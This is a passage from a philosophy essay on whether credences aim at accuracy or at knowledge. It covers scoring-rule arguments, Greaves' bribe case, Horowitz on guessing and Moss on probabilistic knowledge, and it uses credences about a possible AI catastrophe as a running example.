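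Meacham's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if the score measures only accuracy, the principle of choice may bring in other considerations. For example, a principle that rejects any credence in God's existence if a higher one is available would, together with the Brier score, imply that everyone should be certain that God exists. Nobody would call that a justification from accuracy alone. Pettigrew's principles refer to chances and evidence, so he needs to explain why a person who cared only about accuracy would adopt them. Meacham points out that two people could have the same credences but different evidence. Only one of them may violate an evidential norm, although both have the same view of what is likely to be accurate. A veritist could avoid this by counting whatever a person is certain of as evidence. But then anything a person became certain of in a nightmare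 would count as evidence, and Meacham rejects that notion of evidence as too thin.

In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) concedes that he has no answer to a sceptic who asks why objective chance should matter to her. He says his chance-based principle "sits at normative bedrock". The concession is reasonable, but it weakens veritism. Accuracy may still be the only thing worth having in a credence, but the rules for seeking it under uncertainty do not all follow from its value. A veritist can say that, by the probabilities Ben's evidence supports, Ben should expect a worse score from 1% than from 20%. But the reason for using those probabilities instead of Ben's own has to come from something other than the value of accuracy.

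### Trading one truth for others

Selim Berker objects to how accuracy-first philosophers pursue accuracy as a goal. According to Horowitz's *Guesswork* (2026), Berker's complaint is that they treat rational belief as a gamble, in which a gain on one proposition can make up for a loss on another.

Hilary Greaves devised the best-known case of this kind. Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out to play. Emily knows all this, so she can match her credence about each of the ten to that chance.

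If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a chance of 0.5 of coming out. She is exactly right about the child in front of her, so she gets no penalty there, but her credence of 0.5 in each of the others adds a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten are certain to come out. She gets the maximum penalty of 1 for the child she can see and none for the rest, so her total is 1.

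In general, her expected total is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

The total rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, and is 2.125 at x = 0.5, so even a partial denial helps. This depends on the number of children, since with fewer than four in the summerhouse Emily would do best to believe what she sees. But Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that for any measure of accuracy, someone can construct a case in which denying the obvious improves overall accuracy.

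They nevertheless defend the accuracy-first view by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes butter, the mistake is in her record. A credence is like the detective's record. It is good because it fits the world, and causing the world to match it does not count in its favor.

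On this account, Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe. She has conclusive evidence that a child is in front of her, and she knows that the other ten are coming out, so she should judge that a credence of 1 in all eleven would be more accurate than the credences she has. If she instead believes what she sees, she has no such reason to prefer other credences. Taking the bribe might still be the best act for someone who wanted only accuracy. Building a particle collider might be too, but failing to build one is not epistemically irrational, and neither is refusing the bribe.

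This explains what is wrong with the bribe, but Konek and Levinstein need another principle to criticise Emily. Once she is certain that there is no child in front of her, her own credences imply that she is perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore say that she should estimate accuracy from the chances she knows about, not from her own credences. They allow that this principle isn't fully general. It also relies on the authority of chance, which Pettigrew could not justify to the sceptic.

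Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that the problem is more fundamental. Suppose a reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will do it. Before hearing this, your credence in success conditional on the teacher's claim was 0.5, so conditionalization gives you a credence of 0.5 now. That seems reasonable, since nothing you have learned favours success over failure. But you know that a credence of 0.5 will get a Brier penalty of 0.25, whereas a credence of 0 or 1 will be perfectly accurate.

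Carr's case shows that "expected accuracy" has an unusual meaning in Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalizing maximises it, though the case doesn't refute the proof. Their formula gives a credence of 1 an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though you know your penalty would be 0 if you had that credence. This is because the formula counts the possibility that you fail while being certain of success, which the teacher has ruled out. In general, it scores a credence in every possible case, including cases in which nobody has it.

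Carr concludes that accuracy-first philosophers face a dilemma. If they evaluate credences by how accurate a person would be in having them, they can claim to be describing the pursuit of accuracy, but they must give up conditionalization and even the probability axioms. Michael Caie showed how the axioms fail. Suppose you will do the handstand if and only if your credence in success is at most 0.5. You are then most accurate if you give 0.5 to success and 0 to failure, which don't add up to 1. If accuracy-first philosophers instead evaluate credences in all possible cases, they keep the axioms but can no longer justify their rules as ways of getting closer to the truth. Carr prefers to keep the axioms and says the rules then need some other justification.

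Konek and Levinstein respond to this kind of worry by arguing that epistemic norms are good means to achieving accuracy in the right way, which is by fitting credences to the world. They compare this to choosing a birthday present. You could make sure that your partner likes her present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks, but a good present fits what she already wants. For a case much like Caie's, in which any credence you adopt makes a different one more accurate, they accept that every credence is irrational and say the fault lies with the world. Pettigrew denies that rationality can ever be impossible.

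The comparison with presents helps explain why Emily should believe her eyes, but veritists who accept it must give up part of what they wanted. If accuracy counts only when it comes about in the right way, it is a standard for credences to meet rather than a goal to pursue by whatever means works. The difference is harmless for most estimates. Ana's private opinion, for example, has no noticeable effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe. But if the head of an AI company cuts safety work because she is confident that nothing will go wrong, her confidence makes a catastrophe more likely and so contributes to its own inaccuracy.

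A related problem is that even the ideal of full accuracy is unclear once we include a person's opinions about her own opinions, as *Against the Truth Norm* shows. Suppose a catastrophe is coming and Ana isn't certain that it is. If she became certain of both facts, the second would become false. So she cannot reach the ideal by giving a credence of 1 to everything that is now true.

### Do scoring rules measure accuracy?

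Accuracy-first philosophers hold that credences should be close to the truth, but they also need strictly proper scores to be the right measures of closeness. Patrick Maher defended plain distance as a measure, but it isn't strictly proper. Allan Gibbard accepted that rational people expect their own credences to be best, but explained this by the value of credences as guides to action. As Horowitz reports his view, the conditions philosophers impose on scores to get plausible results serve an aim other than truth.

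Daoust and Côté-Bouchard make a similar case in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* by comparing scores with exam marks. A teacher who gives nothing for a wrong answer encourages guessing, while deducting a mark discourages it, which might be better for training doctors. Both marking schemes reward accuracy, and the choice between them depends on what else the teacher values. Similarly, we could raise a credence's distance from the truth to the power 3/2, or cube it, instead of squaring it. Under each of these measures, full accuracy gets the best score, and a credence's score always improves as it moves closer to the truth.

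The usual objection to these measures is that they make rational people expect other credences to be more accurate than their own. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that this objection appeals to the value of coherence or self-trust. They object similarly to Pettigrew's argument from calibration, in which the best credence to give every proposition in a set, if all must get the same one, equals the proportion that are true. A veritist can value coherence or calibration only as a means to accuracy, so neither can help settle what accuracy is.

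Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also show that intuition doesn't always favour the Brier score. Suppose it rains three days running. One forecaster gave rain a 60%, 50% and 40% chance on those days, and another gave it 100%, 100% and 10%. The first has the lower total penalty, 0.77 against 0.81, but Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the second.

One answer is that an exam mark influences what students do, whereas a measure of accuracy only describes credences people already have, so it needn't reward caution or boldness. That weakens the comparison with exams, but it doesn't settle which measure to use. The ordinary idea of closeness leaves that choice open. Philosophers may well choose a strictly proper score because it gives a better theory of rational credence, but then they can't say they derived the whole theory from the value of being close to the truth.

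A veritist also can't safely leave open which strictly proper score is correct. Pettigrew argues that even if exactly one is, someone who doesn't know which has to consider each outcome under each score, and there may be no alternative credences that are better in every combination. His argument therefore depends on his claim that only the Brier score is legitimate, which makes any counterexample to that claim more serious.

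Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, find counterexamples in the history of science. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They found no sign that it does. This ruled out a stationary ether, but it was consistent with both the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along and the true theory that there is no ether. Suppose a well-informed physicist had given 4% to no ether, 48% to a stationary ether and 48% to a dragged ether. After the experiment, she gives 8% to no ether and 92% to a dragged ether. Her Brier penalty rises from 1.38 to 1.69, although she has eliminated a false theory and doubled her credence in the true one.

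Veritists can reply that she was right to conditionalize, because this maximised her expected accuracy, and that she was unlucky, like Ana when an audit gives a false alarm. Lewis and colleagues find it hard to believe that learning the result of a great experiment was an epistemic misfortune.

Changing the score helps less than one might hope. The logarithmic penalty for the true theory falls from about 3.2 to 2.6. But the physicist's credence in another truth, that the Earth does not drag the ether, has fallen from 52% to 8%. If we add up the penalties for all the truths we can form by combining the three theories, the total rises from about 4.5 to 5.1. That seems a fair assessment of her credences, because she has corrected one error and become much surer of another. A veritist can add that the experiment was valuable because it helped later physicists find the truth.

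This diagnosis is less convincing for another of their cases. In 1999 a scientist gives 45% credence to the true hypothesis that autism has environmental causes that don't include the MMR vaccine, 50% to the hypothesis that it has no environmental causes, and 5% to the hypothesis that the vaccine is a cause. Studies then rule out the vaccine. Her credence in the remaining false hypothesis rises only to 53%, but her Brier penalty rises slightly, from 0.555 to 0.562, when it should have fallen. Lewis and colleagues also consider a defence, citing Dunn and Miriam Schoenfield, that it is better to spread one's credence evenly over the false hypotheses. The Brier score rewards an even spread, but someone who cares only about the truth might wonder why it matters how mistaken credence is distributed.

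Accuracy may not be the only thing that matters, because some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. Kepler's ellipses were nearer to the Earth's real orbit than Copernicus's circles, though neither was exactly right. Suppose AI causes a catastrophe in 2036, and Dana and Ed had both given a 20% chance to a catastrophe between 2036 and 2040. Dana had given 70% to an earlier one and 10% to none by 2040, while Ed had given 10% to an earlier one and 70% to none. If we score these three possibilities, both get a Brier penalty of 1.14, but Dana was surely closer to what happened.

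Joyce responds to the case of the astronomers by looking at their credences in related propositions. Dana gave 90% to a catastrophe by the end of 2040 and Ed gave 30%, but Ed did better on the proposition that there would be no catastrophe before 2036. To favour Dana, we must give more weight to whether the catastrophe happens than to when. Schoenfield argues, against Graham Oddie, that a strictly proper score can reward closeness to the actual world. The Brier score remains strictly proper when propositions have unequal weights. But choosing the weights requires a judgement about which similarities matter, and the aim of having high credences in truths and low ones in falsehoods doesn't by itself supply that judgement.

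### Accuracy as true guesses

Horowitz tries to explain accuracy with fewer assumptions. She begins with guesses because everyone agrees that a guess is true or false. Suppose someone has to choose between two propositions and wants only to choose a true one. Their credences license them to choose whichever they find more likely, or either if they find them equally likely. The choice counts only if exactly one proposition is true. Credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses in these cases.

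If Ana and Ben have to guess whether the catastrophe will happen, they will both guess that it won't. But they will differ if they have to guess either that it will happen or that a fair die will land on six. Ana will guess the catastrophe, because 20% is more than 1/6, and Ben will guess the six. Ana is right and Ben is wrong if the catastrophe happens and the die lands on another number, and the reverse is true if there is no catastrophe and the die lands on six.

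Horowitz reports an argument by Gabrielle Kerbel that replaces the die with coins of every possible bias. Suppose that each bias is equally likely and that a forecaster has credence c in the catastrophe and credence t in heads, where t is the coin's known chance of heads. If the catastrophe happens, she makes a wrong guess that counts whenever t is above c and the coin lands tails. The probability of this is the integral of 1 − t from c to 1, which is (1 − c)²/2. If there is no catastrophe, the corresponding probability is c²/2. Each probability is half the corresponding Brier penalty. If the catastrophe happens, the probability of a wrong guess that counts is 32% for Ana and 49% for Ben.

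So guessing can lead back to a strictly proper score, but only for people who match their credences to known chances, and matching them is one of the norms that Pettigrew hoped to derive from accuracy. Horowitz mostly avoids adding up guesses, and she accepts that her account then supports only a weaker link between closeness and accuracy. Someone could be certain of nothing and yet, by luck, give every truth a higher credence than every falsehood. He would guess as well as an omniscient person, so the account cannot count his credences as less accurate than hers. And if Tim and Jim have credences only about whether it is raining, with Tim at 80% and Jim at 60%, both guess rain and are equally accurate on this account.

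Horowitz can still say that, apart from any particular person, a credence of 80% in a truth is more accurate than one of 60%. Whatever credence in a falsehood we pair them with, 80% licenses a true guess whenever 60% does, and sometimes when 60% doesn't. This claim is weaker than the accuracy-first claim that a person always becomes more accurate by raising their credence in a truth.

Her account also keeps the idea that rational people expect their own credences to be the most accurate, but again with a condition. Suppose Ana swapped her 20% for 10% before taking a test made up of such questions. If she gives 15% to another proposition, she now thinks the catastrophe is the better guess, but after the swap she would choose the other proposition, so she expects the swap to make her guesses worse. The argument rules out every possible swap only if Ana has a proposition at every level of credence.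 Without other credences to compare it with, someone who is 80% sure of a proposition has no reason to expect that credence to produce the best guesses. If the competing proposition has the opposite truth value and a random credence between 0 and 1, she should expect to guess correctly 68% of the time with her current credence, but 80% of the time if she switched to certainty.

Like defenders of the accuracy-first view, Horowitz treats truth as the only standard of accuracy, but she avoids the dispute about how to measure distance from it. She also gives up a general score for a person's credences as a whole, and with it the simple dominance argument for the probability axioms. She doesn't need veritism, the view that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value, because, as she notes, one can accept that credences closer to the truth are more accurate and still think that knowledge or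 rationality is valuable too.

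## How a credence could amount to knowledge

A 20% credence can have the further value of knowledge only if credences can be knowledge, and most epistemologists have assumed that they can't. *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (Pavese 2020) describes the standard assumption that someone who only partly believes that it is raining cannot thereby know that it is raining. *From outside of ethics* (Smartt 2019) gives two reasons why philosophers have kept credences and knowledge separate. First, nobody can know a falsehood, and it is odd to call a credence true or false. Second, a credence between 0 and 1 involves uncertainty, which seems incompatible with knowing.

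Sarah Moss challenged this assumption in *Epistemology Formalized* (2013) and then in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), where she argues that a 0.4 credence that it is raining can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief. If Ana's 20% credence is knowledge, she knows that AI is 20% likely to cause a catastrophe by the end of 2035, not that it will cause one. So Moss has to explain what a person believes when they think something is 20% likely, and how such an opinion could be true.

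### Probabilistic contents

On Moss's account, what Ana believes is a set of probability functions. If D is the catastrophe, the set is

{p : p(D) = 0.2}.

It contains every probability function that gives D a probability of 0.2, whatever probabilities the function gives to other propositions. Moss calls such a set a probabilistic content. (She actually uses probability spaces, which combine a function with the possibilities and propositions it covers, but the functions are enough here.) Easwaran (2018), in a review also titled *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that to believe a probabilistic content is to have credences that fall inside the set. The believer doesn't need to have the set in mind. Ana's credences also fall inside {p : p(D) > 0.1}, so she believes that the catastrophe is more than 10% likely.

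The sets explain disagreement simply. No probability function gives D both 0.2 and 0.01, so Ana's content and Ben's are inconsistent, just as two full beliefs are when they cannot both be true. Carl's own contents are inconsistent too. He gave 20% to the catastrophe and 90% to its not happening, but every probability function that gives 0.9 to no catastrophe gives 0.1 to a catastrophe, so no function belongs to both contents. *Believing Probabilistic Contents* (Campbell-Moore and Konek 2019) makes the same point about someone who is 80% confident of rain and 80% confident of no rain. This explanation of Carl's mistake is shorter than the dominance argument, but it assumes that people ought not to believe inconsistent contents. Campbell-Moore and Konek defend that assumption for an important class of believers by proving that these believers are open to a sure loss from a set of bets exactly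 when their contents are inconsistent.

Having a credence of 0.2 is different from believing that the chance is 0.2. Suppose someone draws a coin without looking from a box that holds one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin. She can reasonably be 50% confident that it will land heads, even though she knows that the chance of heads is either 0 or 1. If her credence were a belief that the chance is 50%, it would contradict what she knows, but the two are plainly consistent.

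A credence is also not a belief about evidence. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that her evidence supports the catastrophe to degree 0.1 or to degree 0.3. She might reasonably settle on a credence of 0.2, even though she is sure that her evidence does not support the catastrophe to degree 0.2. MacFarlane (2019) writes in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* that, for Moss, thinking that snow is likely requires only a high credence in snow, and is not a belief about how often it snows or how confident some person or group is.

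Full beliefs fit the same scheme. Strictly speaking, someone who believes that Paris is the largest city in Europe gives zero probability to London being larger. That would make full beliefs rare. According to Easwaran, Moss answers that we attribute beliefs loosely, much as we say that a meeting starts at three when it starts a few seconds later.

On an older description, Ana and Ben have attitudes to the same content, the proposition that the catastrophe will happen, and the numbers are part of those attitudes. Smartt thinks this can't explain why they disagree. Someone who believes that a friend is in Amsterdam and someone who only hopes so have different attitudes to the same proposition, but they don't disagree. The comparison is weak, because hoping that something is true doesn't involve taking a view on whether it is. Someone who believes a proposition and someone who disbelieves it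 do disagree, though they too have different attitudes to the same content. Moss can defend probabilistic knowledge even if the older description is right. Pavese points out that Moss's claims about contents and about knowledge are independent, so someone could treat the number as part of the attitude and still hold that some credences are knowledge.

### What people say they know

One of Moss's two main arguments is that people already talk as if credences could be knowledge. "She knows that it is probably raining" is an ordinary thing to say about a woman who has heard dripping from the gutter. Moss takes this literally to mean that the woman has a high credence in rain and that this credence is knowledge.

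Someone who thinks only full beliefs can be knowledge will say that the woman knows some proposition about probability, but it is hard to say which one. It can't be that the present chance of rain is high, because it is either raining or not, so the chance is 1 or 0. If it were a proposition about her own confidence, her brother could not contradict her by saying that it probably isn't raining, since he may know how confident she is. Perhaps she knows that her evidence supports rain. But then her brother, who has looked out of the window and seen a leaking pipe, could agree with her and still say that rain is unlikely. A defender can reply that the relevant evidence changes with the conversation and may sometimes include what the brother saw. That reply may work, but it makes the meaning of a simple sentence rather complicated.

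Ordinary speech is weak evidence about what knowledge is, and Moss doesn't rely on it alone. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she described someone choosing a birthday present for a friend, Jones. The shopper thinks Jones is unlikely to smoke and fairly likely to enjoy flowers, so she buys flowers instead of cigarettes. According to standard decision theory, credences should guide choices like this one, so the shopper is reasoning with credences. It would be strange if the shopper could think these thoughts but not say them, so Moss concludes that a sentence like "it's unlikely that Jones smokes" expresses a credence. If so, it is natural to read "she knows that it's unlikely that Jones smokes" as attributing knowledge that consists in a credence.

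Moss also argues that people acquire credences in the same ways they acquire knowledge. Smartt lists these ways as testimony, perception, inference, memory and reasoning that doesn't depend on experience. If a reliable friend tells you that the library is open, you can come to know that it is open. If she tells you that it is probably open, because she saw lights on, you end up with a high credence that it is open. The two cases seem so alike that we would need a special reason to call only the first opinion knowledge.

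### Credences that are right by luck

Moss's other main argument is that some credences are justified and accurate but still defective, like Smith's belief that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. In a case from Moss's 2018 book, which Smartt quotes, Alice takes part in a psychology study with her friend Bert. The researchers inject her with adrenaline without telling her what it is, then send her to meet him. She notices her fluttering nerves and becomes confident that she finds Bert attractive. She probably does, but her confidence comes from the injection.

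The 2013 paper uses a case about mail-order flies. The version below has invented details and numbers so that readers can compare such a credence with its score.

A biology teacher orders a jar of fruit flies. Some of the flies carry a gene that has no visible effect, and the proportion varies widely from jar to jar. The supplier tests a large sample of flies for each jar and prints the result on the label. Her jar is labelled 20%, and 20% of its flies do carry the gene. She takes out a fly at random and is 20% confident that it is a carrier. It is natural to say that she knows the fly is 20% likely to be a carrier.

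Now suppose the supplier's printer has developed a fault. It labels each jar with a random choice from 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and nobody has noticed. The teacher's jar happens to get the right label. She trusts it for the same good reasons, takes out the same fly and has the same credence. But this time she is right about the jar by luck, so on Moss's view her credence is justified but is not knowledge.

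The teacher's accuracy score is the same with or without the fault. Her Brier score is 0.64 if the fly is a carrier and 0.04 if it isn't, so her expected score, given the true proportion of carriers, is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A different scoring rule would not distinguish the two cases either, because a score depends only on the credence and the truth value, and the fault changes neither.

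A veritist can distinguish working printers from faulty ones by scoring the practice of trusting their labels. On jars like the teacher's, where 20% of the flies are carriers, someone who trusts a working label has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the printer is faulty, a label that gives the proportion as q adds (q − 0.2)² to that penalty. This adds about 0.157 on average over the nine possible labels, for a total of about 0.317. Someone who ignored the labels and always stayed at 50% would have a lower penalty, 0.25. So a veritist can explain why the faulty labels are a bad source to rely on. But the teacher's own credence is as accurate as it would have been with a working printer, so on the veritist's view it is just as good. Some veritists may accept this and say that only the source is defective. Moss's argument is for people who think the credence is missing something too.

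*Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* argues that a credence counts as knowledge only if its accuracy results from the thinker's cognitive ability.

When the printer is faulty, the teacher's credence matches her evidential probability, but she still lacks knowledge. She has read the label and has no reason to doubt it, so her evidence supports 20% whether or not the printer works. One could object that her evidence is different in the two cases. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. On that view, when the printer works, the teacher's evidence may include the fact that 20% of the flies are carriers, whereas when it is faulty, it includes instead only the fact that the label gives that figure. But as far as she knows, labels of this kind are usually reliable, so the fact about the label also supports a credence of about 20%.

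A credence can also match the evidence by accident. Suppose someone has excellent evidence that supports a 20% credence in a catastrophe, but ignores it and takes that number from a dream. Her credence fits her evidence, but she doesn't hold it because of the evidence, so it lacks the connection to the evidence that knowledge requires.

### Truth, safety and sensitivity

Credences can be knowledge only if they can be true. Moss gives a deflationary account of truth, on which calling an opinion true adds nothing to the opinion. On this account, Ana's 20% credence is true if and only if the catastrophe is 20% likely. Moss rejects the proposals that a credence is true when it matches the objective chance or when it matches the evidential probability.

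As MacFarlane notes, anyone who believes that another person knows a probabilistic content must believe that content too. So Ben cannot say that Ana knows the catastrophe is 20% likely while he keeps his own credence at 1%. But he can calculate her Brier score for each outcome without agreeing with her.

One argument appears to show that only credences of 0 and 1 are ever true. The catastrophe will happen by the end of 2035 or it won't. If it will happen, it is not 20% likely. If it won't happen, it is not 20% likely either. Therefore it is not 20% likely. MacFarlane discusses a version of this argument about a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at, and he thinks Moss is right to reject it. Ana is certain that the catastrophe will either happen or not happen. The argument needs the different premise that it is either certain to happen or certain not to, which has the content

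{p : p(D) = 1 or p(D) = 0}.

Ana's credences fall outside that set, so she has no reason to accept the premise. MacFarlane finds it harder to explain how she should now regard the opinion she will form once she learns the outcome, because that opinion will be inconsistent with her present one.

Smartt wants a fuller account of what in the world makes a credence true, and he suspects that many philosophers will find probabilistic knowledge only as strong as its account of truth. In *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, Schimmelpfennig (2023) gives objective chance a central role and makes probabilistic truth relative. The deflationary account gives Ana no new way to check her credence, because to find out whether it is true, she has to ask again how likely the catastrophe is.

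Moss understands safety in much the same way. The teacher's credence is safe if she could not easily have thought a fly was 20% likely to be a carrier when that was not its actual likelihood. With the faulty printer, she could easily have received a jar labelled 20% in which 70% of the flies were carriers, so her credence is not safe.

Sensitivity also applies to credences. The teacher's 20% credence is sensitive if she would not have held it had the probability that her fly was a carrier been different. Suppose that 70% of the flies in her jar had been carriers. With a working printer, the label would have read 70% and she would have been 70% confident. The faulty printer might still have printed 20%.

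A credence can be sensitive even when the corresponding full belief is not. Suppose someone holds one of a million lottery tickets. If she fully believes that it will lose, her belief is not sensitive, because she would believe the same if it were going to win. But if she is only highly confident that it will lose, her credence is sensitive. Had losing not been likely, perhaps because the organisers had sold only two tickets, she would have known and been less confident. This fits the common judgement that she knows her ticket will probably lose but doesn't know that it will.

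Safety is harder to define precisely. Philosophers usually call a belief safe if it isn't false in any nearby possible world, meaning any way things could easily have gone. Even if the printer works, there is a nearby world in which the teacher's fly is a carrier. In that world, it seems, the fly is certain to be a carrier, not 20% likely to be one. By this reasoning, her credence is never safe, and neither is almost any other credence between 0 and 1.

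Moss replies that what is likely in another world depends on how we describe that world. The 20% estimate is wrong if we describe it as the world in which the fly is a carrier, but right if we describe it as the world in which the teacher reached into the jar a second later. MacFarlane objects that this lets people destroy knowledge just by choosing a description. Someone may buy a lottery ticket because she vividly imagines the world in which it wins, but she still knows that it will probably lose. He suggests that Moss stop asking what is true in other worlds and look for a different condition that excludes luck.

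The fly example suggests such a condition, which is that the person's method could not easily have given her a badly wrong number. This condition doesn't depend on whether any particular fly is a carrier, but it does require deciding how far off a number must be to count as badly wrong. If the supplier tests 400 flies from a batch in which 20% are carriers, the result could easily be 18% or 22%. So the teacher may not know that her fly is exactly 20% likely to be a carrier, but she may know that the probability is between 15% and 25%.

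### Whether "knowledge" only renames the luck

A critic might accept all these judgements about the teacher but deny that knowledge explains any of them. When the printer is faulty, she is right by luck, and adding that she doesn't know seems only to restate this. We could say more precisely that her credence is unsafe, but that doesn't require any claim about knowledge either.

Moss's answer appeals to the original Gettier cases. Most philosophers say that Smith's belief about the ten coins is flawed because it isn't knowledge. If that explains what is wrong with a lucky belief, it should explain what is wrong with a lucky credence equally well, and one explanation is simpler than two. According to Smartt, Moss's main strategy is to argue in this way, showing one similarity after another between credences and familiar examples of knowledge until there seems to be no principled reason to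 treat them differently. This should persuade anyone who already thinks that Smith's belief is worse for not being knowledge, but not a veritist who thinks that the fault lay only in how Smith arrived at the belief and not in the belief itself.

Moss can add that knowledge matters for other reasons. In Easwaran's example, someone knows only that a restaurant is probably to the left, but that is enough to make it irrational for her to turn right. Moss proposes that people should act on what they know, including what they know about probabilities, and she uses this to explain why courts should not convict people on statistics alone.

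Pavese argues that knowledge also explains why people succeed. A good explanation should hold in similar situations too, and a lucky opinion can't provide one. Suppose the biology teacher needs about ten carriers for an experiment. She is 20% confident that each fly is a carrier, so she takes 50 and gets about ten. If the printer works, her credence explains her success well, because a different jar would have had a different label and she would have taken a suitable number of flies. If the printer is faulty, she also gets about ten carriers, but the label could just as easily have read 70%, and then she would have taken 15 flies and got about three carriers.

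The critic can reply that the credence's safety is the explanation here, and that calling it knowledge adds nothing. Moss's best response may be to follow Williamson, who holds that no list of conditions such as truth, justification and safety adds up to knowledge. If he is right, "not knowledge" can't be just another name for "unsafe" or "lucky", but it is also harder to say exactly what test a credence has to pass to count as knowledge.

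### Knowledge as one aim or the only one

According to the knowledge view, a credence fully succeeds only if it amounts to knowledge. For Ana's 20% credence to fully succeed, the catastrophe must be 20% likely, her credence must rest on good evidence, and her method of reaching it must not have worked merely by luck.

Moss, the view's main defender, is a pluralist in section 5.3 of the 2013 paper. She holds that people ought to maximise the expected accuracy of their credences and also ought to have credences that are knowledge. The teacher with the mislabelled jars can meet the first demand but not the second. According to Smartt, Moss goes further in the 2018 book and proposes a norm for belief on which a person's credences should constitute knowledge. Someone could accept this norm and still think that accuracy is valuable in its own right.

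A stronger thesis is that knowledge is the only aim of credence, and that accuracy matters only because it contributes to knowledge. This extends Williamson's view that full belief aims at knowledge and not just at truth. He calls mere belief "a kind of botched knowing". He likewise argues that knowledge is the norm for assertion, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to do so. By extension, if Ana's 20% credence is not knowledge, it is a botched attempt at knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

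Williamson stated these views about full belief and assertion, so they don't commit him to the thesis about credences. Simion comes closer to that thesis, since her claim about inquiry covers credences, but she allows a lesser aim where knowledge is unattainable. Moss is more accommodating to credences than Williamson. She told Marshall that we can agree with Williamson that knowledge is first, "But that doesn't mean credences have to be second."

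Anyone who makes knowledge the only aim has to explain why some credences that fall short of knowledge are better than others. Ana's 20% seems much better than a 97% credence that came from a nightmare, even if neither is knowledge. A defender could say that Ana's is closer to knowledge, but would then need to explain what "closer" means without relying on accuracy.

The thesis also has to avoid rewarding vagueness. Someone who believes only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0 and 1 rules out no probability function. She can't be wrong, so she easily meets the conditions for knowledge, but she has told us nothing. A defender can reply that it is better to know more, and so to know a narrower range. But suppose Ana can know only that the probability is between 5% and 40%. The usual scoring rules require a single number, so the aim of accuracy gives her a reason to choose one,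 while the knowledge norm forbids her to believe anything more precise than that range. A pluralist who accepts both has to say which takes priority.

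## Judging a probability after the outcome is known

Suppose that 2035 ends without a catastrophe. Was Ana's 20% right?

On the accuracy-first view, the ideal credence was 0 because the catastrophe did not happen, and Ana's credence was above that. If the catastrophe had happened, the ideal would have been 1, and her credence would have been further from it. So no credence between 0 and 1 can be ideal, however good the evidence behind it. Horowitz adds that a middling credence, unlike a full belief, cannot be true or false.

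On the knowledge view, a middling credence can be both true and completely successful. If Ana knew in 2026 that the catastrophe was 20% likely, her credence fully achieved its aim. She would have known more if she had found out whether the catastrophe was coming, but that doesn't make her credence defective. Similarly, someone who knows that a town has over 10,000 inhabitants would know more if she had the exact figure, but what she already knows isn't defective.

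### Actual and expected accuracy

A veritist can say that Ana fell short of the ideal without saying that she made a mistake. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* gives the example of a poker player who should have a credence of about 0.0001 that her next hand will be a royal flush, unless she knows someone has rigged the game. Suppose she gets one. Her Brier penalty is 0.9998, almost the worst possible. A drunk at the next table who was 99.99% sure she would get one had a more accurate credence, with a penalty of almost 0. But if the probability was 0.0001, his expected penalty before the deal was 0.9997 and hers was 0.0001.

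Actual accuracy depends on the outcome, while expected accuracy averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected Brier penalty is again p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is now the probability of the event and q is the credence. The first term comes from not knowing the outcome, and nobody can avoid it without more evidence. The second comes from holding a credence that differs from the probability. If the catastrophe was 20% likely on the evidence available in 2026, Ana's expected penalty of 0.16 came entirely from the first term, while Ben's included an avoidable 0.0361 from the second.

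So the veritist can sensibly say in 2036 that Ben's credence was closer to the truth but Ana's was the better one to have had. But this assumes that p was 0.2. If p was 0.01, Ana's credence was the one with the unnecessary 0.0361 of expected inaccuracy. The absence of a catastrophe is consistent with both values of p.

### The winning lottery ticket

The knowledge view also has a problem with hindsight. Suppose Lucy holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets, only one of which wins. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't seen the result. By the usual judgement about lotteries, she knows she has probably lost, but she doesn't know she has lost. Turri reports in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases* that people deny that someone knows her ticket will lose if she has learned only that 99% of tickets lose.

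Once we learn that Lucy won, we withdraw the claim that, before she saw the result, she knew she had probably lost. As Schimmelpfennig writes of a similar case, the lucky winner has not probably lost. To call an opinion knowledge is to share it, and a person who is certain that Lucy won can't share the opinion that she probably lost.

If Lucy turns out to have lost, we can still say she was right to think she had probably lost, because anything certain is also more than 50% likely. But if she thought she was exactly 99.9% likely to have lost, we must withdraw the claim that she knew this, because her ticket is now 100% likely to have lost.

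Likewise, anyone who is certain in January 2036 that there was no catastrophe must deny both that Ana knew it was 20% likely and that Ben knew it was 1% likely. Ana also held the less exact opinion that a catastrophe was more than 10% likely, which will seem false in hindsight if nothing happens and true if the catastrophe comes. The reverse is true of Ben's opinion that it was less than 10% likely. So if nothing happens, Ben will look better than Ana on this standard too, but he still won't count as having known anything, because he settled on his number out of embarrassment.

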